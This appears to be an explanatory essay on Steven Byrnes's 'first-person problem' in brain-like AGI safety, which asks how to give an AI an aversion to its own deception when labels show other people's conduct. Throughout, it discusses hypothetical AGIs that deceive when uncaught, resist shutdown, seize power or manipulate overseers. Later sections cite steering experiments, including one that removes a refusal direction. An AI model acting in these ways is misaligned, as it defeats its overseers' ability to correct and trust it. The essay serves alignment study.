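# The first-person problem in Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI

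## What is the first-person problem, and for what kind of AI does it arise?

The first-person problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems with the motivations their designers intended. People can easily collect and label examples of others behaving well or badly, but nobody knows how to use such examples to give an AI desires about its own behavior.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws largely on neuroscience, named the problem in 2021. He came across it while looking for a way to make a future AI honest and helpful, and has returned to it several times since. Whether the problem arises depends on the kind of AI.

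### The machine

Byrnes writes about brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means an AI that can figure things out and get things done roughly as people and whole societies can. A brain-like AGI is a future AI of this kind that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime, whether engineers copy them from the brain or discover them independently. Byrnes isn't recommending that anyone build it. He compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who can do that work without being in favor of earthquakes.

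The problem assumes a kind of AI that does not exist yet. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his January 2026 announcement of a revised edition of his main series, Byrnes guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI is between 5 and 25 years away, though he added that it might be more or less. He does not think today's language models are early versions of it. He argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn from reward, and he calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes". The first-person problem, as he states it, is therefore not about current chatbots, and a reader who expects language models to lead to superintelligence may conclude that it concerns a machine nobody will build. But Byrnes extends his warnings to reward-trained agents in general, so the worry doesn't depend entirely on someone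 building a brain-like AGI.

The technical name for the category is model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes uses the term in a minimal sense, which he explains in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*. Reinforcement learning is why a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. A model lets the child foresee that touching the stove would hurt, and so avoid it. Textbook versions usually make reward depend on the state of the world and the action taken, but Byrnes holds that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

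Such a machine would start with no concepts. It would find patterns in what it senses, then patterns among those patterns, until it had a world-model, a learned store of concepts and predictions. No programmer would have written the entries in this store, and none would have a label that a human could read. Byrnes imagines opening it up and finding line after line like "entry 98,739 tends to come before entry 24,567,982". Somewhere in the store would be the concept of deception, spread over an unknown number of entries, and whatever the AI uses to represent itself.

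The AI assembles thoughts from this material. A thought can be a memory, an observation or a plan, and each one has a valence, meaning how appealing or aversive it is to the AI. A thought with positive valence stays, leads to follow-up thoughts and begins to control behaviour, while one with negative valence goes away and another replaces it. For example, if someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café instead, they act on whichever thought has the higher valence. A brain-like AGI "wants" things in this sense, and Byrnes insists that the word applies to it exactly as it applies to a person who wants to get out of debt. An engineer who would like such an AGI to be honest therefore has to ensure that the thought "I will lie to him" is aversive when it comes up.

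Byrnes thinks the brain determines a thought's valence, or whether the thought is good or bad, in two steps. First, hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, each score the thought on one dimension, such as whether something sweet is about to arrive or whether tears will follow. He calls their joint output a scorecard. Then the innate circuitry of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can't interpret the raw thought, combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and similar states to determine the valence.

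A Thought Assessor can respond to a thought alone, without any outward event. For example, the thought of eating candy right now is enough for an assessor to predict sweetness. Byrnes also describes an assessor for crying that has learned to respond to the neurons representing kittens in cold rain. Those neurons are still part of the world-model and still help the person recognise a wet kitten, but picturing the kittens now also brings on tears.

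Assessors learn by a method called supervised learning. After each guess, a signal supplies the right answer, and the assessor adjusts to come closer next time. For an assessor that predicts sweetness, the right answer comes from the tongue. An AGI has no use for predictions about cortisol or goosebumps, so its programmers would draw up their own list of assessors. Byrnes suggests some for safety, such as "this thought or plan involves me being helpful", and some for the task, such as "this will lead to a better solar panel design". He would add perhaps 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, only so that the programmers can monitor what the AGI is thinking about. A formula would combine the safety and task scores into an overall valence, preferably not by adding them, because a very high score on one count shouldn't make up for a disastrous score on another.

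The assessors still need correct answers to learn from, and no sense organ detects helpfulness. The obvious idea, and Byrnes's starting point, is to have the AGI watch YouTube while people label the moments when each assessor should respond. Before deploying the AGI, they would turn off the labels and freeze the assessors. Byrnes isn't sure about freezing them, because the world-model will keep growing and the assessors may need refresher sessions to keep up. A more basic problem is that the safety assessor is meant to detect "this thought or plan involves *me* being helpful", and the people in the videos are all someone else.

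### Three ways of wanting to be helpful

Byrnes came to the first-person problem while asking what would make an AGI corrigible. He uses the term in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's broad sense, in which a corrigible AI is trying to do what its supervisor wants it to try to do. People are sometimes motivated this way, so in 2021 he asked how it works in people. He found three quite different motivations that can look alike from the outside.

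One motive for being helpful and honest is the expectation of reward or blame. Someone with this motive helps you because they enjoy imagining your praise, and avoids deceiving you because they dread imagining you finding out. Byrnes expects something like this by default from an AGI whose programmer rewards it by pressing a button on a remote control. He doesn't want this because the AGI will eventually think of a deception with no chance of getting caught, and it will then have no motive to reject the plan.

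Empathy is a better motive. If I help you out of empathy, I do it because I love seeing you happy, and I dislike the thought of deceiving you because I picture you hurt. But some deceptions make people happier, so an AGI that cared only about its supervisor's feelings would have no objection to manipulating the supervisor into contentment, as long as the supervisor never noticed. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could install empathy reliably. People can suppress their built-in sympathy and use their general intelligence to predict what someone will do, as they would with a complicated machine. He sees no reason why an AGI couldn't do the same.

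Byrnes prefers a motivation based on concepts. Some people avoid manipulating others because they don't like being manipulative and don't like thinking of themselves as that sort of person. This motivation works where the other two motivations fail, because manipulation is still manipulation even if nobody discovers it or it leaves the victim better off. Byrnes saw two ways to install it. Programmers could show the AGI many labelled scenarios, or they could find whatever in its world-model corresponds to the English words "helpful" and "manipulative" and mark it good or bad directly. He thinks these methods are more similar than they seem, since people learn much of what those words mean by generalising from examples.

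Byrnes ran into two difficulties. The first was that the AGI would probably end up with somewhat incoherent motivations, which would conflict in unusual situations. He hoped to address this with an approach he calls conservatism, in which the AGI rejects any plan over which its motivations conflict, keeps looking for one that they all approve, and does nothing if it finds none. He called the second difficulty the "1st-person problem", wrote that he was stuck on it, and asked his readers for ideas.

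### Alice deceives Bob

Byrnes's standard example is a video in which Alice deceives Bob. Anyone can find such a video and label it "deception". If the labelling works, the AGI is likely to become averse to Alice deceiving Bob, or to deception in general, rather than to the intended thought, "I, the AGI, am deceiving Bob". Starting from words doesn't solve the problem, because making the concept of helpfulness appealing is different from making the thought "I am being helpful" appealing.

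In a research agenda some months later, Byrnes put the same point in terms of data. He wrote that third-person data, labelled examples of what other agents do, is easy to get but unhelpful. Developers need first-person data, which is about the AGI's own conduct, and a way to turn third-person data into first-person data would be the "golden ticket". In his series on brain-like AGI, which first appeared in 2022, he wrote that if someone told him their AGI dislikes being deceptive, he would congratulate them, but if they told him it dislikes it when *people* are deceptive, he would urge them to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone.

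The video of Alice and Bob is consistent with either dislike, but the two lead to very different behaviour. An AGI that dislikes being deceptive can fully satisfy that preference by not deceiving anyone. An AGI that dislikes deception wherever it occurs can act on that preference only by doing something about the billions of people who sometimes lie, and a very capable AGI might be able to do a great deal. The first dislike is a first-person preference, a desire about what one does oneself. The second is an impersonal preference, a desire about how the world turns out, whoever brings it about.

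His revisions of 2024 and 2026 left this statement of the problem as it was.

### A small calculation

A toy calculation helps show how hard it is to attach the dislike to "I" without also attaching it to Alice. Byrnes sometimes uses a simplified picture in which the valence of a thought is a kind of average of the valences of its parts, so the thought of a moon poster on the wall gets some of its appeal from the moon and some from posters. The calculation below uses the simplest version, in which the valences of the parts add up. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Byrnes.

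Suppose we want an AGI that is indifferent to what Alice does but cares about its own conduct:

- v(Alice) + v(deceives) = 0
- v(Alice) + v(helps) = 0
- v(I) + v(deceives) = −10
- v(I) + v(helps) = +10

The first two lines force v(deceives) and v(helps) to be equal. The last two lines must then have equal totals as well, but we wanted totals 20 points apart, so no choice of values works. In an additive model, the gap between helping and deceiving has to be the same for every agent, including the AGI. The closest fit, measured by total squared error, is −5 for deceiving and +5 for helping, whoever is doing it. The AGI's preference for helping over deceiving would then be half as strong as we wanted for its own actions, and it would have the same preference about Alice's actions, where we wanted none.

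Stronger labels on the videos don't fix the scheme. If Alice's deceptions are labeled −10 and her helpful acts +10, the additive AGI will prefer helping to deceiving by the full 20 points in its own case, so examples of others will have shaped its desires about itself. But it will care just as much about Alice's honesty as about its own, and Byrnes wants an AGI like that switched off.

An AGI doesn't have to be additive, and human motivation is not additive. In *Intuitive self-models 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes distinguishes ordinary thoughts ("now solve for x") from self-reflective ones ("here I am at the desk, solving for x"), and he argues that self-reflective thoughts have valences of their own. In his example, a person who can't get out of bed finds the thought "myself getting out of bed" appealing but also finds the feel of the pillow appealing, and the two motivate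 opposite actions. If "myself doing X" can have a valence that X alone does not, then the preference in question is at least possible.

If the AGI has an extra term for each pairing of an agent with an act, it can match all four targets by setting the valence of every single part to zero, the pairing of "I" with "deceive" to −10, and the pairing of "I" with "help" to +10. The remaining difficulty is whether it will learn those values. Each video supplies a pairing with Alice, Carol, or some stranger, so the AGI can fit all the videos perfectly whether its own two pairings are set to −10 and +10, both to zero, or to +10 and −10. Which values it learns depends on how its learning algorithm happens to generalise. It might generalise the way we would like, but more videos of other people won't determine this, because none of them shows the AGI itself deceiving or helping.

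Choosing the training labels is also difficult. Suppose the labeller is training the assessor for "I am deceiving someone". Strictly, the correct label for the video of Alice is "no", because Alice isn't the AGI. The same is true of every other video, so an assessor that learns to answer "no" to everything will get a perfect score. If the labeller writes "yes" for Alice instead, the assessor can learn a good deal about deception, but it will learn to detect deception by anybody.

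### Labelling the AGI's own actions

The one straightforward way to get the missing data is by letting the AGI act and labeling what it does. Byrnes accepts this as a solution of a kind, but calls it the scary one.

Programmers can label an AGI's deception as bad only after it has deceived someone and they have caught it, and such acts may be dangerous. Engineers who train agents by reward already work this way. They run the agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, they turn it off, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for quite a while. He argues that it will stop working when an agent becomes so good at planning that it treats the programmers' habit of switching it off as another obstacle to plan around. By then, programmers may not get the chance to label and correct a bad action.

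Even if no single act does much harm, the labels are ambiguous. Programmers can punish only the dishonesty they notice, so every statement they label "dishonest" is also one that the AGI got caught making. "Don't be dishonest" and "don't get caught being dishonest" fit those labels equally well. The programmers will also label the lies they miss as honest, and then the second rule fits the data better than the first. Byrnes imagines an AGI in training that makes a clumsy attempt at deception and is penalised. This happens a few more times, then the programmers notice no deception for three months, and everyone concludes that the problem has gone away. He sees some hope in conservatism, because an AGI averse to both lying and getting caught might be safe enough if it rejected any plan that triggered either aversion, but he still thinks the approach is fraught.

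Good behaviour is no easier to label than bad behaviour. To reward "I am being sincerely helpful", the programmers would have to catch the AGI when it was sincerely helpful, but an AGI that is biding its time will do the same helpful things for other reasons. Unless the programmers can see why the AGI acted, they will reward the helpful act whatever its motive. This trains the AGI to seek praise and avoid blame, a motivation Byrnes rejected at the start because it fails as soon as the AGI is sure it won't get caught.

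## Is the problem real, and can it be avoided?

The only direct way to get the missing labels is dangerous, so it would be convenient if the first-person problem were not real or could be avoided. There are arguments for both, and Byrnes has answered most of them.

### Would an AGI apply the lesson to itself?

When Byrnes described the problem in his 2021 research agenda, a commenter asked why it was a problem. The commenter imagined an AGI that understands deception well and thinks it is bad when Alice deceives Bob. If the AGI then learned that it was quite similar to Alice, wouldn't it conclude that its own deception was bad too? The commenter suspected that this reasoning was naive and asked where it went wrong.

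Byrnes replied that the last step isn't logically required. An AGI can think it's bad for Alice to deceive Bob but good for it to do so itself, without contradiction, much as a football fan can hate one team's goals and love the other's. The AGI may know that it resembles Alice, but this is a fact about the world, and knowing it may not change what the AGI wants.

The commenter then wondered whether any capable agent would learn to put itself in another's place because it is useful, and mentioned experiments suggesting that crows can do something similar. Byrnes answered that understanding someone's point of view is different from changing your own goals because of it. He can think it good for spiders to eat flies, and imagine being a spider trying to catch one, without wanting to eat flies himself. Understanding others is useful to a capable agent in many ways, but changing its goals rarely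 is, because an agent that stops wanting something usually gets less of it. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect an AGI to put itself in the place of either Alice or Bob unless its designers have given it something like human social instincts.

The commenter accepted this, adding that most AIs wouldn't start wanting ice cream by watching a person enjoy it. They also restated Byrnes's worry in a weaker form, saying that an AGI might apply the lesson to itself by default, but that nobody has an argument that it will.

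The weaker form is more defensible. The spider example applies to an AGI that has finished learning its desires and might reason its way to new ones. During training, a desire can spread without reasoning. In the simple additive model, for example, an aversion to Alice's lies automatically becomes an aversion to everyone's lies.

Byrnes gave another reply that covers that case too. He wants the AGI to treat its own deception as very bad and "to literally not care about people being deceptive to each other", so he doesn't want it to step in when it sees one bystander lying to another. The commenter conceded that they hadn't thought of this. An AGI that judges itself exactly as it judges Alice has learned a rule about everybody instead of the rule Byrnes wanted, which applies only to the AGI.

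### Should an AGI care specially about its own conduct?

Some readers will reject that aim, perhaps because they think an AGI should have only impersonal preferences. The video of Alice would then be fine as it is.

Byrnes has some sympathy with this view. He thinks people could do with far fewer first-person preferences, and he blames them for several things he dislikes, including competing for credit, avoiding blame, and treating harm one causes as worse than harm one allows.

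Thomas Nagel draws a similar distinction in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He calls a reason agent-neutral if one can state it in general form without essentially referring to the person who has it, and agent-relative if one can't. "There should be fewer lies" gives everyone an agent-neutral reason, while "I should not lie" gives me an agent-relative one. The two conflict if I can prevent five lies by telling one. For an AGI with only the impersonal dislike, deceiving its supervisor would be the right choice whenever it expected this to reduce total deception.

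Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter may reply that one lie is better than five. Byrnes doesn't try to settle that question. He is concerned with early AGIs, which nobody will yet have good grounds to trust. Until there are "super-reliable 12th-generation AGIs", he would like an AGI to regard a bad event it had nothing to do with as much less bad than one that was its fault. He expects such an AGI to be cautious and to do nothing when in doubt. He dislikes a similar distinction between acts and omissions in people, but he thinks it is a good trait for a powerful machine that may be mistaken.

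An AGI that cared only about its own conduct might find a loophole by building a second machine to do what it would not do itself. Byrnes thinks the human notion of fault is robust enough to cover this. If he built a robot that robbed a bank and then said the robot had done it, he wouldn't fool anyone, including himself. But this only helps with an AGI if its notion of fault is as broad as his. The AGI would have to learn that notion from examples too, and most of the available examples are of other people's faults.

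### Can a powerful AGI keep such preferences?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers in AI safety, has a more fundamental objection. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes says his impression is that Yudkowsky expects a powerful AGI to have preferences purely about future states of the world, and thinks this leaves no room for corrigibility. In a comment under the post, Byrnes cites discussions involving Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares as strong evidence for this reading, though he hadn't asked them if it was right.

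"Corrigible" has a narrower meaning in this dispute than in Christiano's usage. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off-switch if the switch breaks, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. An AI that cares only about the future has a reason to resist being switched off, because it then can't bring about the future it wants. Giving it a kinder goal doesn't obviously help. Byrnes describes an AI that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer. It might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take apart the overseer's brain to find out exactly what those preferences were, and then satisfy them.

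An agent can be perfectly consistent and still care about what happens along the way, not only about the future. One argument that seems to suggest a powerful AI would care only about the future is that other agents waste their resources. Yudkowsky imagined a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on, repeatedly paying to return to the pizza they started with. Byrnes points out that this is a waste only if the customer cares which pizza they end up with. If they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, they are paying a few cents for entertainment.

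Byrnes sketches an AI with both kinds of preference. It considers possible plans and gives each one two scores:

- how well the plan matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips";
- how well it matches "the humans will remain in control".

The AI then combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The second preference is for humans to remain in control throughout, including in the final state. An AI that only wanted humans to *end up* in control could disempower them now and give the power back much later.

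Byrnes argues that this AI would keep its second preference, even though dropping it would let the AI make more paperclips. To drop it, the AI would have to plan the change, and it would judge that plan by its current preferences. A plan to stop caring about human control scores very badly on human control, so the AI would reject it. It would reject a plan to build an uncontrollable successor for the same reason. Mixed preferences can be stable in this sense, though Byrnes admits that the argument doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident.

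Byrnes also admits that an AI with mixed preferences will be worse at making paperclips than one that cares about nothing else. In another comment under the post, he describes the AI he has in mind as "only modestly less powerful", and still able to modify itself and pursue creative goals. As evidence, he points out that people have mixed preferences and still invented rocket engines. He rejects the opposite extreme, an AGI with no preferences about the future, arguing in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that it would do nothing of note and that a less careful company would soon outcompete its makers.

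A reader who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook thought Byrnes had misunderstood Yudkowsky, whose view, on this reader's account, allows for a powerful AI that cares about the whole course of events. The reader also expected the two-score design to fail, because an AI that searches hard enough for plans with a high combined score will find some that are terrible. Byrnes replied that he was rebutting an argument that this line of research is doomed, not claiming to have a plan that works. He seems to be right on that narrower point, since humans show that mixed preferences and considerable ability can go together. But the human example is weaker evidence about an AI that is far more capable than any person and searches far harder for loopholes.

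A corrigible AGI doesn't necessarily need first-person preferences. The preference that "the humans will remain in control", for example, doesn't mention the AGI. In the same exchange, Byrnes said that whether a preference refers to the agent is independent of whether it is purely about the future, and that all four combinations are possible. The examples below are partly his.

| | Refers to the AGI itself | Doesn't refer to the AGI |
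|---|---|---|
| **Purely about the future** | "I will be rich in fifty years" | "There will be lots of paperclips" |
| **Also about what happens on the way** | "I am being helpful" | "The humans will remain in control" |

Byrnes thinks preferences in the top row give an AGI an incentive to seize power and resist shutdown, whichever column they are in. An engineer could therefore try to avoid the first-person problem by aiming for the bottom right. But, as with deception, an AGI that wants humans to remain in control, no matter who threatens that control, has a reason to police everybody else.

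### Choosing a target that leaves out the self

In March 2023, Byrnes published a plan that takes the impersonal route. He called what it would achieve "mediocre alignment" and described the plan as roughly what he would propose if someone published a dangerous brain-like AGI algorithm tomorrow.

Byrnes introduces the plan with a story in which the person you most admire tells you that the moon is the best thing there is, and this changes your life. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would be horrified to hear that a supervillain planned to blow the moon up. These reactions arise because the moon has acquired a high valence, which affects any thought involving it, so nobody has to teach you each one separately. Byrnes proposes giving the concept "human flourishing" a high valence in an AGI.

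First, the programmers would train the AGI until it understood the phrase "human flourishing", which it would need to do to follow what people say. They would then show it videos and record which parts of its network became active when someone said the phrase. Those parts might represent something else, such as a person saying these words on YouTube, so the programmers would study when the parts became active and what they connected to. Once satisfied that they had found the right concept, they would edit the AGI to give it an extremely high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.

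An AGI that cared only about human flourishing might forget to recharge its batteries. In principle it could work out each time that recharging serves that goal, but Byrnes doubts that a real agent could function this way. He would let useful steps acquire some valence of their own. Some of these might later compete with the original goal, and he can only hope that human flourishing keeps a much higher valence.

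Byrnes chose the concept of human flourishing over "I am being corrigible and helpful" partly because of the first-person problem. Without excellent tools for reading the AGI's thoughts, the programmers could find the second concept only by labelling the AGI's own helpful acts, and they can't check whether those acts are sincere. The AGI can learn about human flourishing by watching other people. Separately, Byrnes doubted that a docile helper was the right thing to build.

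The plan gains this convenience but loses the caution that Byrnes wanted from first-person preferences. An AGI devoted to human flourishing has no particular reason to do nothing when in doubt, or to care whether it caused the harm itself. Because its main desire is about an outcome, it also has the usual incentive to gain and keep power.

The outcome is vague because "human flourishing" in the AGI's world-model is a bundle of associations, and no possible future will match it perfectly. A very powerful AGI would look for the closest match, which could be strange. Byrnes imagined it taking over the world and stopping human society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless version of the video game *The Sims*, if the game matched better than anything it could do with real humans. It might also bring about a wonderful future. He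 said he didn't know which would happen or how to find out.

Byrnes thinks the AGI is unlikely to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't be content with a paper circle taped to the ceiling, and would reject any plan to make themselves content with it. He worries more about timing, because the programmers must make their edit after the AGI understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to resist them.

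By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become more doubtful. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, he lists the 2023 plan as an example of one of two general approaches to alignment, both with severe problems that may or may not be solvable. His main complaint about this approach is that it gives the AGI good desires at one moment and relies on them staying good much later, after the AGI has learned a great deal and thought of options that nobody foresaw. He had written two posts on this difficulty during the year and was still "quite confused". He was also uneasy that no agent with such a motivation system has ever existed, and the approach struck him as "a hacky mess".

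His 2026 revision of the series illustrates the main complaint with an analogy. Parents can often shape a child's behavior at home, but years later, in a distant city, the grown child may find that different habits and beliefs suit them better. A brain-like AGI would likewise go on learning after it left its programmers' control, so an edit made in its "childhood" might not last. Freezing the edited valence wouldn't solve this, because the pattern that once meant human flourishing could come to mean something else. A first-person target would face the same problem, because "I am being helpful" is also a learned concept whose meaning could drift.

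## Could engineers find and edit the AI's concept of itself?

The 2023 plan avoids the first-person problem by choosing a target that leaves out the self. The more direct remedy is to open up the world-model and work on the self. Suppose an AGI is watching Alice deceive Bob, and its programmers can read its thoughts well enough to do four things:

1. find the self-concept, meaning whatever in the world-model represents the AGI itself as the one thinking and acting;
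2. tell a thought like "I will do X" from a thought like "Bob is doing X";
3. take the thought that the video produced, "Alice is deceiving Bob", and put the self-concept in Alice's place;
4. make the new thought, "I am deceiving Bob", strongly aversive, while leaving the thought about Alice as it was.

In the toy calculation, this means directly setting the value for the pairing of "I" with "deceives", which no number of videos can supply. The video is still useful because it gives the programmers access to the AGI's concept of deception without having to wait for the AGI to deceive someone.

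### Looking for an entry without a label

Byrnes was already considering something like this in 2021. He wrote that he was stuck on the first-person problem because he wasn't clear enough about what self-reflection would look like in a world-model. He hoped that interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network's internal activity represents, could identify a thought as "I will do X" rather than "Bob is doing X" even if nobody knew what X was. Engineers would then need to find the AI's concept of itself only once, and could rely on the labelled videos for the many different things X could be. He had no particular reason to think this would work, but thought it was worth trying.

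A commenter on his research agenda was more hopeful. They vaguely remembered an experiment in which researchers had found the neurons for one concept and replaced it with another, and thought the self-concept might not be too hard to identify. The work was *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), in which Damai Dai and colleagues traced individual facts to small groups of neurons in the language model BERT and could sometimes change a fact by altering its neurons.

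Facts are relatively easy to find in a model. To learn where it stores the capital of France, researchers can ask it for the capital and see which neurons contribute to the answer. It is less clear what to ask an AGI to find its self-concept, especially if its world-model has no labels. In 2021 Byrnes imagined looking for the concept of deception in much the same way he later planned to look for human flourishing. In his example, the word activates a few thousand entries, and a video of Alice deceiving Bob activates tens of thousands more. The entries activated both times might be the concept, but he didn't know how anyone would check.

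Engineers could look for the self in a similar way, by comparing what is active when the AGI does something with what is active when it watches someone else do the same thing. But many other things differ between the two cases. An AGI that is acting sends commands to its motors, sees the scene through its own camera and perhaps expects a reward. The comparison would turn up entries for all of these, and if engineers attached an aversion to the wrong one, such as "my camera is moving", it wouldn't stop the AGI from lying in an email.

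### The Active Self

In 2024 Byrnes wrote a series of eight posts on intuitive self-models, the pictures that people have of their own minds, partly to find out what engineers should look for. In *Intuitive self-models 3. The Active Self* (2024), he describes the central concept, that of an inner agent that seems to cause one's decisions. He first called this agent the homunculus and renamed it the Active Self in January 2026. My Active Self seems to cause my decision to leave a party but not a remark I blurt out, although my brain causes both. The concept is narrower than "I". If someone regrets having lost their temper, the "I" that regrets it is mainly the Active Self, while the "I" that lost its temper is the whole person, including the brain and body.

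Byrnes thinks children get this concept by first learning about others. A child who handles a rock soon learns what to expect from it, but a live mouse keeps surprising them, so they come to treat unpredictability as a property of the mouse. Some unpredictable things also have predictable results. We can't foresee exactly how someone will reach for a cup of coffee, but we can foresee that they will drink it. Byrnes says we represent this pattern with a frame, "X wants Y", with slots for the agent and the result. A toddler then finds the same pattern in their own mind. An appealing thought comes up, some planning follows that the toddler couldn't have predicted, and the appealing thing often happens. The toddler's brain concludes that something in their mind wants the appealing thing, and this something is the Active Self.

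This helps the engineers, because a single frame may work for both other people and oneself. "Alice wants coffee" and "I want coffee" would then differ only in what fills the first slot.

However, Byrnes says the Active Self doesn't correspond to anything real in the brain. Brains can therefore lack it or have it in other forms. He says people with dissociative identity disorder have more than one, and some people who meditate extensively lose it altogether. An AGI will have a very different upbringing from a human child, so engineers who look for its Active Self may find several, or none.

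Byrnes also argues, in *Intuitive self-models 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, that self-models affect motivation less than people think. Many meditators who report no sense of making decisions were still writing books or pursuing tenure. People who identify with a universal consciousness still want admiration for their ordinary selves. He does think self-models can influence motivation by changing which thoughts bring up which others. For example, the idea of driving to the beach may be appealing until it brings to mind the traffic.

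If Byrnes is right, engineers would have to change the valence of thoughts in which the AGI itself appears, such as "myself deceiving my supervisor", and not just convince the AGI that it is an honest machine.

Byrnes's account of willpower suggests that such a change could do a lot of good. A man trying to quit smoking might find the idea of a cigarette appealing but the thought of himself smoking aversive. He may still grab a cigarette on impulse, before the second thought comes up. But if he starts planning to drive to a friend's house because the smell of smoke there will wear down his resolve, he has to think about himself and his own motives, so the aversive thought comes up and he drops the plan.

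The same reasoning suggests that an AGI averse to "myself deceiving my supervisor" might still tell quick lies but would struggle to keep up a long and careful deception, which is far more dangerous. Deception is not Byrnes's own example. The reasoning also assumes that an AGI's most sophisticated planning involves thinking about itself, as Byrnes believes human planning does.

### Putting the AGI in Alice's place

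Byrnes makes his most specific proposal for the first-person problem in a few sentences near the end of the eighth post, where he lists what he got out of writing the series. Suppose the AGI has ended up with something close to the usual human self-model. While it watches a video of Alice helping Bob, engineers might find a data structure that they interpret as the frame "X helping Y", with Alice as X and Bob as Y. They could then edit the frame so that X is the Active Self and Y is the supervisor, and make the result trigger positive valence.

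He adds that any solution will almost certainly require mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a network's inner workings, so a solution is hard to plan in detail. He also says a lot could still go wrong, though he felt much better able to think about the problem than before.

The plan requires the AGI to have a humanlike self-model, as Byrnes himself stresses, and it may not have one. The plan could also fail if the AGI doesn't store "Alice is helping Bob" as a frame with separate slots. If the helper, the help and the person helped are all blended into one pattern of activity, the engineers can't remove Alice and leave the rest.

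Even a clean edit might not be enough, because the same act can be described in many ways. A person who hates lying can tell a lie and think of it as tact. Likewise, an AGI edited to be averse to the thought "I am deceiving my supervisor" might adopt the same plan under the description "I am sparing my supervisor a distraction". The edit would help only if the plan also brought the first thought to mind.

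Byrnes revised his assessment between versions of his main series on brain-like AGI. In the July 2024 version, which predates his posts on self-models, he suggested that engineers might use interpretability tools to find out how the AGI represents itself and then manipulate its thoughts "or something", or that further research on human social instincts might help. In January 2026 he replaced both suggestions with an update. He called the self-model series "a giant rabbit hole" that he had gone down partly to solve this problem, and said it had left him with a vague idea, the edit described above, but "little hope that it would actually work".

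He gives no reason for the pessimism in that passage. He continues to study social instincts as a separate path to safe AGI.

### Videos of "AI Joe"

One reader of the series suggested showing the AI labelled videos of itself, to avoid having to edit its self-concept directly. The reader doubted that they had a good direct pointer to themselves, since a person's mind and body seem to separate in an out-of-body experience, but they did have a good idea of the person their friends would describe. An AI could learn about itself in the same way. It would understand "I am being honest" roughly as "there is an AI called Joe, Joe happens to be me, and my goal is that people who see what Joe does would say he is being honest."

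If the videos record things the AGI has really done, this is just the dangerous method of letting it act and labelling the results. But the programmers could also stage videos of Joe telling lies that the AGI never told, which would give them labelled examples of misconduct without the AGI having to misbehave.

The difficulty is in the words "happens to be me". The philosopher John Perry wrote about a similar case in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), though Byrnes doesn't use it. Perry was following a trail of sugar through a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker as Perry went round and round a counter, but he couldn't catch up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper. In a variation, Perry sees the messy shopper in a mirror and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself.

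Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true and about him, but it only made him look for someone else. He stopped and fixed the sack when he came to think "I am making a mess". An AGI that has learned from videos that Joe's lies are bad may be in the position Perry was in before he realized the shopper was him. It has a reason to monitor Joe, but not yet a reason to monitor what it says itself.

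A capable AGI would presumably work out before long that it is Joe. Byrnes's account of associations suggests that this could help. The thought "I will lie to him" might bring to mind "Joe will lie to him", which is aversive, just as the beach brings to mind the traffic. But this works only if the AGI makes the connection when it matters. If it copied itself to another server, it might decide that the copy isn't Joe. The reader's version also has a goal that depends on what people watching Joe would say, so a lie that nobody would recognise as a lie would fully satisfy it.

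### Looking for the self in language models

Researchers can look inside language models for something like a self-concept, although Byrnes doesn't regard these models as early brain-like AGIs. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activity, and researchers can steer a model by pushing its activity along one of these directions while it runs. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction from chat models made them refuse fewer harmful requests without losing their general abilities.

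*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports a direction for self-referential processing in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In both, it is about 6% of the way through the network. It is almost unrelated to the direction for refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.063 in the larger model, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 the same direction. So at least some models have a fairly distinct internal signal for processing that concerns themselves. Byrnes's remedy needs more, because the engineers must be able to tell who is doing what to whom, and then change it.

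Another experiment shows how easily engineers could pick the wrong signal. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads 40 short summaries, 20 written by the model and 20 by people, and says whether the author of each was "Me" or "Someone else". Steering the larger Llama model along one direction strongly affected its answers. But the researcher had derived that direction from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, rather than from anything about the self. Most of the effect also came from steering at words outside the summary being judged.

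An engineer who searched for whatever changes a model's "Me" answers could therefore find a measure of uncertainty and mistake it for the self-concept. An engineer who made this mistake with an AGI might make it averse to deceiving someone when it is unsure what comes next, but not when it is confident.

### Making self and other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model represent itself and others more alike, without first finding its concept of itself. They took the idea from research on empathy, which suggests that unusually altruistic people have more overlap between their neural responses to their own pain and to other people's.

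The researchers tested language models on a story about a burglar called Bob. In the story, the model is in a house with Bob, and only the model knows which room contains an expensive object and which contains a cheap one. Both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks the model where it is. The researchers counted a response as deceptive if the model recommended the room with the cheap object.

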